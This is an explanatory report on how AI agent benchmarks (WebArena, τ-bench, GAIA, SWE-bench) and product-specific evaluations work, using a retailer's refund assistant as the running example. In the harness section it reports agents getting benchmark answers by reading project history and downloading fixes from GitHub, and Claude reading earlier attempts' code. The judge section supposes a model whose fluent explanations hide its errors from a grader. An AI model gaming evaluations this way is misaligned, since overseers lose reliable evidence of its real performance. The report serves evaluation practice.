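The new grader checks many tasks by looking at the requests that the browser sends to the site. This works for an agent that clicks through the forum like a person. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) describes an agent called Baya that uses the sites' programming interfaces instead. Baya can create the requested forum post without the browser sending the request that the grader checks for, so the grader may not count the success. Baya's developers therefore returned to the older outcome checks for many tasks and based their main comparison on 581 of the 812 tasks. *Web$hell* (2026) used the Verified grader but scored 789 tasks, because its researchers could no longer download the copy of Wikipedia that the other 23 require. Both papers report results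 under the benchmark's name, but their percentages cannot be ranked directly against each other.

WebArena-Lite is a selection of 165 WebArena tasks that is cheaper to repeat. Recent models still fail many of them. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026), a human review, reports 102 failed runs for GPT-5.5 even in the strongest setting. The model often got stuck in scrolling loops, stopped exploring too soon or answered before it had enough information.

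### τ-bench: serving a customer

τ-bench comes from Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, wrote 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. The shop has 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders, all invented. The agent has 15 tools for reading and changing these records, and a written policy that it must follow.

In τ-bench, GPT-4 plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see. In one task it plays Mei Davis, who is in debt, sad and "very brief". She wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves her more money, but she wants to hear both amounts.

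The agent has to confirm who she is, find the order and look up the prices. The policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so she can't do both. Returning the bottle saves $54.04 and the exchange saves $41.64. The agent should tell her this, get her agreement, and process the return with the refund going to her credit card. It can take up to 30 actions, counting messages and tool calls.

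When the conversation ends, the grader compares the shop's database with the goal state, in which the only change is that bottle's return, refunded to that card. It also searches the agent's messages for "54.04" and "41.64". Each check gives 0 or 1, and the score is their product, so a correct return with a missing price scores 0. The conversation's wording can vary between runs without affecting the grade.

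This is fast and objective, but it can miss a breach of policy, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge. An agent that returned the bottle without asking Mei Davis to confirm would break the shop's rules and still get the point, because the database would look the same.

The τ-bench paper compared twelve models and didn't test any people. OpenAI's GPT-4o came first, with 61.2% of the shop tasks and 35.2% of the airline tasks. Without the policy document, GPT-4o's shop score fell by only 4.4 points, to 56.8%, whereas its airline score fell from 33.2% in that experiment to 10.8%. The shop's rules are close to common sense, so a model can guess most of them. A retailer with unusual rules would therefore learn little from a model's shop score about how well the model follows such rules, even though the shop tasks look similar to the retailer's own.

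### pass^k and pass@k

Yao and colleagues also measured how consistently agents handled the same task across runs. Programmers already used pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. This suits coding, where a developer can run tests on ten attempts and keep one that works. A shop can't choose among several attempts at a customer's refund, so Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the chance that all *k* attempts succeed.

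If an agent attempts a task *n* times and succeeds *c* times, the estimates for that task are:

pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*, and it is zero if *k* is larger than *n*. The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks.

Suppose the agent handles Mei Davis correctly in six of eight runs. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight, and 15 of them contain only successes, so pass^4 is 15/70, or 0.21. Only two runs failed, so any four runs include a success, and pass@4 is 1. Counting combinations gives an unbiased estimate of pass^4. Raising the success rate of 0.75 to the fourth power gives 0.32, and with few runs this shortcut is too high on average.

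Two agents with the same average can have very different values of pass^k:

| | Average success | pass^4 | pass^8 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A succeeds 90% of the time on every task | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.43 | almost 1 |
| Agent B always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

GPT-4o's pass^8 in the shop was just under 25%. It would have been about 2% if the model had had the same 61% chance of success on every task, and 61% if it had always succeeded on some tasks and always failed on the rest. So GPT-4o could do some tasks reliably and got many others right only sometimes.

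The pass^8 score is the chance that an agent succeeds in all eight attempts at the same request, not the chance that it serves eight customers in a row correctly. If eight customers arrive with requests drawn at random, agents A and B both have a 43% chance of getting them all right. But agent B's failures are predictable, so a shop could find out which requests it can't handle and send those to staff, whereas agent A might fail on any request.

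### Later versions of τ-bench

In the original τ-bench tasks, the simulated customer can only talk. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom domain that gives the customer a simulated phone with 30 tools, because a phone company's customer also has to do things like switch off airplane mode when the agent asks.

A program builds the telecom tasks from small parts. Each part has a function that causes a problem (such as turning on airplane mode), a step that solves it, and a check on the final state (such as whether the phone has service). Combining the parts gave 2,285 tasks, of which the benchmark uses 114. The program confirms that each task stays unsolved until every step is complete. In this domain the grader uses only the final checks, so the agent's explanations don't affect the score.

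The best early score was 49%, by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Models scored about 20 points higher when they controlled the phone themselves than when they had to guide a customer through the same repair. A company that tested its agent only on the technical part of such a job would therefore overestimate how well the agent does the whole job.

The phone's tools also made the simulated customer more reliable by limiting what it could do. Barres and colleagues put the customer's error rate at 16% in the telecom tasks, with 6% critical errors, compared with 40% and 12% in the original shop tasks. Small differences between two agents' shop scores could therefore come from the customer's mistakes.

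The current version is τ³-bench, which Barres dates to March 2026. Sierra's *τ³-Bench* describes a new banking domain, a new voice version, and corrections to the older tasks. The leaderboard page *τ-bench (airline, original)* reports known faults in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, so airline scores from before and after the corrections aren't comparable.

The banking domain comes from Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026). The shop agent has the whole policy in its instructions, but the banking agent has to search 698 documents about 21 kinds of product, and some of its tools are mentioned only in those documents. To handle a disputed payment, it might have to find the right policy, freeze the card, open the dispute and issue a temporary credit, in that order. The grader still scores the agent by checking the final database.

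At launch, the best model, GPT-5.2, completed about 25% of the banking tasks. Giving it exactly the documents it needed raised this to only 40%, so search wasn't its main difficulty. By May the best score was 37.4%, according to Barres. On Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* page, Qwen3.8 Max now leads with 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 with 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5%. These scores are much lower than the roughly 85% Sierra reports on the older tasks for text agents that reason before they answer.

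The voice version, *τ-Voice*, uses the older kinds of task in a spoken conversation where both sides can talk at once. Sierra tested voice agents from three companies, which completed 31–51% of the tasks with clean audio and 26–38% with background noise, accents, interruptions and a poor connection. Often the agent misheard a letter in a name or email address and couldn't identify the customer, so it couldn't complete the rest of the task. A retailer that plans to put its refund assistant on the phone can't rely on scores from the text version.

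### GAIA: finding an answer

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) argues that benchmarks have become too focused on problems that are hard for people. Its 466 questions, written by people, are meant to be easy to understand but tedious to answer. Some come with an attached file, such as a spreadsheet, a picture or a recording. The agent may use any tools it has, including the live web.

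The questions have three levels. Level 1 questions take up to about five steps and at most one tool, level 2 questions take roughly five to ten steps and several tools, and level 3 questions can take any number of steps and tools. One level 1 question asks how many people enrolled in a particular clinical trial on acne (90), according to a US government website.

A level 3 question starts from the astronomy picture NASA published on 21 January 2006, which shows two astronauts, one much smaller than the other. The agent has to find the picture, identify the smaller astronaut, find out which group of NASA astronauts he belonged to, and look up how long each member who flew had spent in space by August 2023. The answer, "White; 5876", gives the name of the one with the least time and his total in minutes.

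The grader compares the agent's answer with this one after some normalisation, which depends on whether the answer is a number, some words or a list. An agent that finds the right astronaut but the wrong number of minutes gets no points. The question asks for commas in the number of minutes, but the stored answer has none, so the grader has to treat the two formats as equal.

Mialon and colleagues had two more people independently answer each GAIA question to check that it had only one right answer. The researchers kept 68% of the questions as written and corrected or dropped the rest. They estimate that the people checking the questions were right 92% of the time, and report that as the human score. This slightly favors humans in the comparison, because questions that people disagreed about had to be fixed or removed. GPT-4, using plugins that the researchers chose by hand for each question,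 scored 15% and solved none at level 3, the hardest level.

The answers to 166 GAIA questions are public, and the other 300 are kept secret for a leaderboard. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* used the public set, which then had 165 questions. Its best result in 2025 was 64.8%, from a Claude Opus 4 run that cost $666. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using the same scaffold, answered one fewer question correctly (64.2%) and cost $122.

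GAIA's tasks are all requests for information, so an agent can get full marks without sending a message or changing a record. Its successor, Gaia2, which Meta released in 2025, takes place on a simulated phone, where the agent has to act in apps such as email and a calendar. New events can happen while the agent is still working.

### Software that runs agent benchmarks

lm-eval can test a model by sending it a prompt and scoring the reply. An agent also needs somewhere to work. For each SWE-bench task, the evaluation harness has to start a container, which is an isolated system with the right files and software, then let the agent work in it, stop the agent when its time is up, run the tests and delete everything. Developers used to write this code separately for each benchmark. General runners now do it for many.

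Inspect, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, is one such shared runner. Brand and Denain used it to run SWE-bench Verified with tools from the SWE-agent coding scaffold. Some models often failed to call these tools properly and failed the task as a result, though they might have succeeded with other tools. Even when a shared runner gives every model the same procedure, the tools can suit some models better than others.

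Another is Harbor, which has a registry of ready-made benchmarks. Harbor's *sierra-research/tau3-bench* (2026) offers all 375 τ³-bench tasks, in four domains, through a single command. A team can also write private tasks in the same format to evaluate its own product.

A short command can start a run that needs considerable computing resources. CAIS needed 731 containers, built from 2.3 terabytes of files, to run SWE-bench Pro in Harbor. Each task had eight processors, 16 gigabytes of memory and a time limit of 100 minutes.

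CAIS also found that some agents had looked up the answer. The containers included the project's history, which could contain the real fix, and the agents could download the corrected code from GitHub. CAIS hid the history until grading time and blocked GitHub. It warns that the version in Harbor's official registry may not have these changes, so two teams could run the same benchmark with the same runner while only one team's agents had access to the solutions.

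### What the benchmarks leave out

Automatic grading required leaving things out of each benchmark, including some that would matter in a product.

SWE-bench leaves out most of the work of deciding what to build. The agent gets a written issue and, in SWE-bench Pro, a list of requirements, and it can't ask questions. The tests don't measure whether the code is readable or whether the project's maintainers would accept it. The tasks are also short compared with many real projects. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) has 20 much longer tasks, and agents process an average of 27 million tokens per attempt. When it came out, the best agents solved fewer than 30% of the tasks.

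WebArena keeps its sites fixed so that results remain comparable. An agent therefore never encounters a redesigned page, a CAPTCHA, or a price that changes while it is filling in a form. The original checks also test mainly for the change that the user asked for. If the agent had posted the question about a car in New York but also deleted another post, the check on the new post would still have passed.

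τ-bench needs a single correct final database for each of its original tasks, so Yao and colleagues rewrote the customer's instructions until only one outcome was possible. That excludes the cases where two experienced employees might disagree, such as a loyal customer whose kettle broke a day after the return period ended. A retailer may care a great deal about those. The grader also ignores tone, and an agent can be rude to Mei Davis as long as it mentions both prices.

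In τ-bench, a language model plays the customer. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) describes a study that compared simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on the benchmark's retail tasks. The agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The simulated customers were more polite than the real ones and asked more questions. Testing with them understated the agent's performance on the hardest tasks and overstated it on moderately difficult ones.

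GAIA's questions are only in English and are unnaturally precise. Mialon and colleagues point out that a real user would ask something vaguer, and that a useful assistant would respond by citing its sources or choosing the most trustworthy one. They left this out because it is hard to grade. GAIA's scoring also doesn't consider how the agent reached its answer, so an agent that guesses "90" for the clinical trial gets the same point as one that found the answer by reading the page.

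## How a specific application is evaluated

The retailer can test much of what the public benchmarks leave out, because its tests only have to work for one product. It can use its own refund policy, grade the assistant's tone, and include the case of the loyal customer whose kettle broke a day after the return period ended. Most of the work is reading conversations and deciding what counts as a good one.

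### The decision and the cases

Suppose the retailer wants to replace version 11 of its assistant with version 12, which uses a newer model, and to let version 12 refund up to $100 without asking staff. These decisions need different evidence. Palia, Gully and Brooks (2026), in *The Illusion of Evaluation*, point out that choosing between two versions requires testing both under the same conditions, whereas deciding to deploy may need evidence about real outcomes, controls and monitoring. A single confirmed serious failure can justify a fix even if nobody knows how often it happens. They recommend a written record that links each result to one decision.

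The retailer then needs test cases. Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks based on real failures, which a team can find in its bug tracker and support queue. A small set is enough at first because early changes to an agent tend to have large effects. The retailer also has years of refund requests that its staff answered by email.

A team with no users yet can generate test cases. *AI Evals*, a guide by Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, warns that a model asked for "test queries" will write generic, repetitive ones. It recommends first listing the ways requests differ, such as the type of problem, the customer's mood and whether the customer has written before. The team writes 20 combinations of these by hand, has a model produce more, and then has it turn each combination into a message in a separate step. Generated cases can reveal a failure but can't show how common it is.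 For rare and expensive situations, such as a second refund request for the same order, the retailer's experts can write the cases.

Every case needs a correct outcome. Anthropic's test is whether two experts would independently reach the same verdict. The case of the late kettle may well fail that test, in which case the retailer has to clarify its policy or tell the assistant to pass such customers to staff. The set should also include customers who shouldn't get a refund, because otherwise an assistant that refunds everybody would get a perfect score.

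### Reading what went wrong

The next step is error analysis, which Husain and Shankar call the most important activity in evaluation (*Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals*, 2025). Someone who knows the business reads at least 30 trajectories and writes free-form notes on anything that seems wrong. They do this before asking a model for suggestions, which could influence what they notice.

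The reader starts by noting only the first failure in each conversation. If a customer has bought two kettles and the assistant picks the wrong one, it will then quote the wrong price and refund the wrong amount, but there is only one mistake to fix. The reader then groups similar notes and counts them. After that, an AI agent can search the remaining conversations for similar cases, which the reader accepts or rejects. The reader stops when new conversations no longer reveal new kinds of failure, usually after reading 100 or more.

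For the refund assistant, 100 conversations might produce a list like this:

| First failure | Conversations | What the retailer does |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the separate rule for sale items | 11 | Adds the rule to the prompt, which never mentioned it |
| Closes the ticket as refunded although the payment failed | 8 | Writes a code check |
| Refuses correctly but doesn't explain why | 7 | Sets up a judge model |
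| Can't say when the money will arrive | 5 | Gives the assistant access to payment dates |

Two of these problems don't need a grader yet. *AI Evals* advises fixing obvious gaps first and automating checks only for failures that persist. The counts help set priorities, but they aren't estimates of how often customers meet each problem, because the reader chose conversations for variety, which overrepresents unusual ones.

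### Code, judge models and people

Code is the cheapest grader and the easiest to inspect. It can check that a refund went to the right card, for the right amount, and only once. Palia and colleagues note that a log of a tool call establishes only the recorded request and response, so the retailer should check the payment ledger itself. The grader also has to compare the refund with the customer's identity and the policy to check that it was allowed, because otherwise it would pass a completed refund that went to a thief.

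Checks written in code can also be too strict. Anthropic advises against requiring an exact sequence of tool calls, because agents often find valid approaches that the test's designer didn't expect. The retailer might still require the assistant to verify the customer before it pays, since that is a business rule.

The retailer can use a judge model for questions such as whether a refusal is clear. *AI Evals* recommends a separate judge for each kind of failure, each giving a verdict of pass or fail. On a scale from 1 to 5, people disagree about the difference between a 3 and a 4 and often choose the middle to avoid a decision. Anthropic also recommends letting a judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks the information to decide.

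Each judge needs its own test. Under the guide's procedure, an expert labels 100 to 200 conversations for one kind of failure. The team can put 10–20% of them in the judge's prompt as examples and use another 40–45% to improve the prompt. The team keeps the rest for a single final check, because a prompt adjusted many times may fit the conversations used to adjust it and do worse on new ones.

Human graders handle subtle cases best, but they get tired and are worse than code at some tasks, such as counting words. They are often most useful for checking the other graders.

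### One step or the whole conversation

An end-to-end test runs a complete conversation and checks whether the customer got the right result. It is closest to what the retailer cares about, but a lower score doesn't show what caused the drop. *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* (Mullen and Gunderman, 2026) describes developers of coding agents with the same problem, who run a large benchmark, see the score move by a few points and have no idea why.

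Google engineers Mullen and Gunderman recommend adding "behavioral" tests, which each check one observable action. In their example, a user asks about the weather in Mountain View, and the test passes if the agent calls its web search tool. For the refund assistant, one test could check whether it looks up the policy before quoting a return period, and another could check whether it asks which kettle the customer means. When a task has several good solutions, they check the outcome more loosely, for example with a judge model.

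A team can also find the cause of an error by testing one step in isolation. *AI Evals* suggests that if the assistant states the wrong return period in its fourth message, the team should ask for the return period in a new conversation. If the answer is still wrong, the length of the conversation didn't cause the error. Another technique is to replay a real conversation up to the last turn and grade only what the assistant does next.

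Good results on each step don't guarantee a good result overall. If a refund takes four steps and each works 95% of the time, independently of the others, all four work only 81% of the time. A good overall result can also come from a faulty step. An assistant that correctly guesses "30 days" without opening the policy passes the end-to-end test until the policy changes.

### Repeated runs and the release gate

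Anthropic divides tests into two sets. A regression set contains tasks the assistant already does well, so it should pass nearly all of them, and a drop in the pass rate suggests that a change has broken something. A set of hard cases starts with a low pass rate and shows whether the assistant is improving. Once the assistant passes a hard case reliably, the team can move it to the regression set.

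The regression set is necessary because a newer model can break an existing application. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with teams whose prompts and scaffolds were fitted so closely to one model that they could break with a newer one. Some teams kept running the old model alongside the new one.

The retailer runs every case several times and has to restore the order database between runs. Otherwise the second run would start with an order that the assistant had already refunded. Anthropic saw a similar problem in its own tests, where Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the code history left by earlier attempts.

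The release rule can then depend on how serious a failure is. Version 12 might have to pass every run of the identity and payment checks, but only match version 11 on tone. *AI Evals* suggests reporting one rate for checks that block a release and another for problems the company can tolerate. Mullen and Gunderman warn against blocking a change because of one noisy run, and prefer to track pass rates over larger batches.

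Small test sets limit what such a rule can detect. If version 11 passes 80% of 50 cases, the 95% confidence interval extends about 11 points either way. A fall to 74% is a difference of only three cases. Running both versions on the same cases makes the comparison more precise, but a three-case difference still isn't strong evidence.

The guides disagree about when to write the tests. Anthropic recommends writing them before the agent can do the task. *AI Evals* generally advises against this, because nobody can predict how a language model will fail, though it makes an exception for rules that are clear in advance. Mullen and Gunderman would wait until the agent can do routine work. The retailer can reasonably write tests for the rules in its written policy at the start and add tests for tone later, since problems of tone will emerge only from conversations.

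### Correcting the judge's pass rate

Suppose a judge model passes 80% of the assistant's replies, including some bad ones, and fails some good ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) corrects the 80% figure for these errors with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect screening tests.

The formula needs two error measurements, which come from replies that people have also labelled. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of good replies that the judge passes. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of bad replies that it fails. If θ is the true share of good replies, the judge's pass rate *p* is

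p = θ × TPR + (1 − θ) × (1 − TNR)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + TNR − 1) ÷ (TPR + TNR − 1)

With p = 0.80, TPR = 0.95 and TNR = 0.70, θ is 0.50 ÷ 0.65, or about 0.77. Out of 1,000 replies, about 769 are good, and the judge passes 731 of them. It also passes 69 of the 231 bad ones, for a total of 800. *AI Evals* counts an error as the "positive", whereas here the positive is a good reply, so a team should check which convention its tools use.

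This judge's raw pass rate is too high when fewer than about 86% of the replies are good, and too low when more are. The judge also makes versions look more alike than they are. Its pass rate rises by only TPR + TNR − 1, or 0.65, points for each point of real improvement, so a real improvement of 10 points raises it by 6.5.

The correction adds uncertainty. If the retailer measured the two rates on 100 good and 100 bad replies, the interval that Lee and colleagues recommend would run from about 70% to 85%. If its experts had instead labelled 200 random replies, they would have estimated the true rate more precisely, to within about six points either way. A judge like this one therefore saves work only if the retailer can reuse it on later versions without labelling everything again.

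Lee and colleagues show that a team can reuse the two rates if the judge's errors depend only on whether a reply is good or bad. But a new model may make mistakes that are harder to spot. Suppose 75% of version 12's replies are good, two points fewer than version 11's, but it explains its errors so smoothly that the judge's TNR falls to 0.50. The judge then passes 84% of version 12's replies, and correcting with the old rates gives 83%, which makes version 12 appear six points better than version 11.

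*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found such a reversal in real data. Judge models graded answers by two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to questions from MMLU-Pro. The paper measures a judge's quality as TPR + TNR − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than chance. One judge scored 0.64 on Gemma's answers and 0.67 on Qwen's in mathematics, but 0.18 and 0.53 in biology. Using the judge's TPR and TNR on one model to correct the estimates for both could then produce a confident result in the wrong direction.

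Fiedler recommends measuring the judge separately on each model before sharing any rates. The retailer would therefore also need to label some of version 12's conversations, which reduces the saving.

### What 300 passes can rule out

Now suppose the assistant handles 300 test cases without once refunding the wrong person. If its true failure rate were 1%, it would have a 99% chance of passing each case, and its chance of passing all of them would be

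0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

An application that fails 1% of the time has just under a 5% chance of passing 300 test cases without a failure, so at 95% confidence, a perfect result on 300 cases still allows a failure rate of about 1%. At that rate, a retailer with 10,000 refund requests a month could pay the wrong person 100 times a month. For other sample sizes, the upper limit after a perfect result is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases, or about 6% for 50 cases.

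The calculation assumes that the cases are independent and represent what customers actually send. Running 100 cases three times doesn't provide 300 independent cases, and a set without any fraud attempts can't show how the application handles fraud. Searching hard for failures may uncover many without showing how often ordinary customers would cause them.

### Testing with live traffic

Some problems appear only when real customers use the assistant. In a shadow deployment, version 12 receives the same messages as version 11, but customers see only version 11's replies. The retailer has to give version 12 a simulated payment tool, or both versions could issue the refund. Shadow deployment works well for single replies but less well for conversations. If version 12 asks which kettle the customer means, it gets no answer, because the customer is replying to version 11.

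In an A/B test, some customers get version 12 and the rest get version 11. This measures what customers do, but it can take a long time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in resolved requests from 80% to 82%, the retailer would need about 6,000 conversations per version, which takes 24 days at 500 conversations a day across both versions. The choice of measure matters too, because an assistant that breaks the policy by refunding everyone would probably score very well on customer satisfaction.

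Sampled review means reading some live conversations after they happen. *AI Evals* suggests reading 10 to 20 a week between larger reviews, emphasizing unusually long conversations and repeated attempts. Some of the sample should always be random, because customer complaints and automatic flags miss failures that nobody has noticed yet.

| Method | Time | Reproducibility | Risk to customers |
|---|---|---|---|
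| Tests before release | Often minutes or hours, once the team has built them | High if every run starts from the same state | None |
| Shadow deployment | As long as it takes to collect enough traffic | Low, because outputs and data change between runs | None if the tools can't act |
| A/B test | Days or weeks | Low, because customers and seasons change | A worse version affects real customers |
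| Sampled review | Staff time every week | Others can reread the records but may judge them differently | The failure has already happened |

Large companies face similar problems. In *REAP*, Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues (2026) report from Meta that A/B tests of coding agents take weeks and may worsen the experience of the developers who use them, while shadow deployments give irreproducible results. They therefore build benchmarks automatically from production sessions.

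Live testing and release tests work best together. *How are evaluations used differently in CI/CD vs. monitoring production?* (2025) recommends that when monitoring finds a new kind of failure, the team add examples of it to the set it runs before each release. The cost of a live failure also depends on the product's limits, such as the $100 cap on refunds, which limits the retailer's losses even when every grader has missed the problem.

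### Running private tests on public software

The retailer can use lm-eval instead of building its own evaluation harness, because lm-eval's task files can point to a private dataset as easily as to a public one. The retailer could collect 300 old messages, have staff label each one as a refund, an exchange, a delivery question or a case for a person, and write a prompt that asks the model for the label. lm-eval would run the messages through several candidate models and count how often each model's label matches the staff's. This tests how well the models sort messages, but not the complete assistant with its tools.

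For whole conversations, the retailer can follow the design of τ-bench. It would replace the benchmark's shop with a domain of its own:

- its actual refund policy
- copies of its tools, which read and change a test database
- invented customers and orders in the same format as the real ones
- instructions for the simulated customer in each case
- the correct final state of the database.

In the leaking kettle case, the correct database state contains one new refund, for that order and to the original card. The retailer would also have to check anything the database doesn't show, such as whether the assistant asked for confirmation. It should read some of the simulated conversations to catch the simulated customer's mistakes.

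The retailer could run these tasks in Harbor, but Anthropic warns that such a framework is only as good as the tasks run through it. The agent in the test also has to work roughly as it does in production, so if the retailer tests its model in the framework's standard scaffold, it is testing a different product.

A team whose product resembles a public benchmark can reuse the benchmark's tasks. To compare versions of a coding agent cheaply, *DeltaSelect* (Conn, 2026) looked for tasks in the DeepSWE benchmark whose single-run results correlated with the full benchmark score. Only 22 of the 113 tasks had a correlation of at least 0.50 in nearly all resamples. Conn used a small selection of tasks to revise an agent's instructions, and the 13 evaluations cost $27.86 in total. The final version cost 58% less to run than the first. Its score rose from 36% to 42%, but that difference could easily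 be chance (p = 0.326).

Conn stresses that a team must first run its current version in its own setup, because published scores come from a different scaffold. A retailer could learn about its programmers' coding agent this way, but would still have to write its own test cases for refunds.

### What teams do in practice

Pan and colleagues surveyed people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. They based their main results on 86 agents in production or a pilot. For evaluation, they report that 74% used human review, 52% used judge models and 42% used rules.

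Only 31 people answered that question, so these percentages could be off by 15 points or more. Respondents could choose several methods, so the answers show that 74% use human evaluation, but not that they depend primarily on it, as the paper's abstract says they do. Some of this review is part of the product's normal operation, as when an engineer approves each action an agent proposes, which catches errors but doesn't necessarily produce a pass rate.

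Fifteen of the 20 teams interviewed had no fixed set of tasks with expected outputs and relied on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring. The other five had built their own set, four of them from existing material such as logs and support tickets. Every team that used a judge model also used human review. On some teams, experts reviewed the cases the judge scored with low confidence and a random sample of those it scored with high confidence.

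Many teams had practical reasons for not building a test set. Regulated fields had little public data, and two teams spent months collecting and labelling their own. Another team had to adapt its agent to each client's tools and local language, so one test set wouldn't have worked for every client. It may not be clear how well an agent that helps with insurance approvals is working until a claim loses money or a patient's approval is late.

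The sample came largely from the researchers' professional networks and from events about agents, and it is now more than a year old, so it can't establish how common each practice is today. It does show that teams with working products often did without the kind of test set that Anthropic recommends. The guides draw on experience, and none of them includes a controlled comparison between teams that follow their advice and teams that don't. Husain and Shankar also sell a course on evaluation, and Anthropic and Google sell models.

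### Moving standards and private scores

The retailer's idea of a good reply may change as its experts read more replies. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) calls this "criteria drift". In the study, nine practitioners used a tool to grade how well a model extracted the names of things from social media posts, and the tool turned their criteria and grades into automatic graders.

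Some participants added criteria when they saw a new kind of mistake, and others reinterpreted the ones they had. Two of them first failed any output that contained something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to pass those in which most items were proper nouns. Another participant was unsure whether "Nike" was acceptable if the post had said "#Nike", and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

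Shankar and colleagues argue that more time might not have settled the criteria, because people were adapting them to the outputs they saw. The study was small and used an unfamiliar task, so the retailer's refund staff may start with firmer views. They could still find that a reply which follows the policy exactly is infuriating to read. If they then change their standard, the old labels no longer match it, and the retailer needs to recheck the judge it tested against those labels.

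Drift can also make an evaluation more lenient. Experts who have read hundreds of slightly evasive refusals may start to accept them, and the pass rate will rise even though the assistant hasn't improved. To detect this, the retailer can mix some old conversations into each new batch without telling the experts and see whether their verdicts have changed.

The team that builds the assistant usually also chooses the cases, writes the graders and sets the threshold for release, and may have promised a launch date. *AI Evals* recommends giving one domain expert the final say on quality, which avoids long arguments in a small company. But if nobody else labels the same conversations, the company can't tell whether another expert would agree. A second person could label a sample independently. Palia and colleagues also suggest that an independent or cross-functional reviewer should challenge the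 team's interpretation.

An application's test scores mean little to anyone outside the company that wrote the tests. If one supplier reports that its refund assistant passes 92% of its tests and another reports 85%, the second may have written harder tests. Neither supplier can easily publish its tests, because they contain customers' data and details of a private policy. A retailer choosing between the two assistants would have to run both on its own cases.

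Even the retailer's own scores are hard to compare over the years, since it keeps adding new failures and retiring old tests. *AI Evals* recommends also tracking business metrics for long-term trends. The retailer could count incorrect refunds and customers who have to write again about the same order, as long as it keeps both definitions the same.

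## What a general score can establish about one product

A retailer choosing a model for its refund assistant can look up public benchmark scores before writing its own tests. Suppose one model completes 85% of τ-bench's retail tasks. The retailer would need several further assumptions to conclude that the model will handle about 85% of its refund requests correctly, and any of them could be false even if the benchmark's developers made no mistakes.

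### Validity depends on the claim

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its developers say it measures. τ-bench is meant to test, among other things, whether an agent follows a shop's rules. But Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o did almost as well on the retail tasks without the policy document. A high retail score is therefore better evidence that an agent uses tools well than that it follows a policy.

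Ecological validity is how closely a test resembles real conditions. A written exam on the refund policy could measure knowledge of the rules very well and still have little ecological validity, because customers don't send the assistant exam questions.

Evidence transfer is the argument that a result from one system and setting still holds for another. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) illustrates the need for this argument with pneumonia-detection software, which performed differently from hospital to hospital. There was evidence that such models could exploit information specific to one hospital.

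In educational testing, where much of this theory comes from, validity belongs to a proposed interpretation and use of a score, not to the test itself. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, applies this view to AI. Whether τ-bench is valid depends on the claim its score is used to support. The same 85% might be strong evidence that an agent will pass further tasks written to τ-bench's rules, but only weak evidence for a claim about the retailer's customers.

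Makers of self-driving cars specify the roads, weather and traffic in which a car is meant to operate, and its test results cover only those conditions. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that every deployed AI system needs such a specification, and that it should be part of any claim about the system.

### Good studies that don't join up

A company often tries to connect separate pieces of evidence. Reynolds recommends describing each study by five things: the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome recorded and the period covered. Two studies can use the same phrase, such as "legal tasks", and differ on all five.

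In one of his examples, a model correctly answers 90% of a benchmark's legal questions when given the relevant texts. A separate study finds that lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in memos drafted by a product that searches a legal database. Suppose both results are true, but the product's search misses a controlling case on 20% of requests and nothing in the memo reveals the omission. One memo in five then goes out with a serious defect that the two results could not have predicted, because neither study tested for missing cases.

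Sellers of legal research tools advertised them as free of hallucinations because the tools drew on trusted databases. Reynolds cites a preregistered study that later found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries for two of these tools.

The combination can fail even when all five descriptions match. Suppose a benchmark score *B* predicts how often an agent's draft contains an error, *D*, and staff then review the drafts, which gives a final outcome *Z*. The correct calculation is

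P(Z | B) = Σ P(Z | D = d, B) × P(D = d | B), summed over the possible draft outcomes *d*

The first term on the right is the chance of each final outcome given both the draft and the benchmark score. A study that averages over all agents doesn't supply it.

Suppose a strong model makes 10 errors in 100 refunds, a weak one makes 30, and staff catch 80% of the errors overall. If staff catch 80% of each model's errors, they miss 2 from the strong model and 6 from the weak one. But if the strong model's errors are subtle, staff might catch only 5 of those 10, while catching 27 of the weak model's 30. The overall rate is still 80% (32 of 40), but staff now miss 5 errors from the strong model and 3 from the weak one.

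The retailer can avoid this chain by measuring errors in its own reviewed refunds. Reynolds calls this replacement, because the local result replaces the benchmark rather than confirming it. To learn whether τ-bench scores predict anything about its own work, the retailer would have to run several models on its cases, not just the one it has already chosen, and see whether those with higher τ-bench scores make fewer errors.

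### Six problems between a score and a decision

Palia, Gully and Brooks, who work at Microsoft, use the phrase "illusion of evaluation" for the mistake of treating a result as support for claims beyond what anybody measured. Palia and colleagues divide the problem into six challenges:

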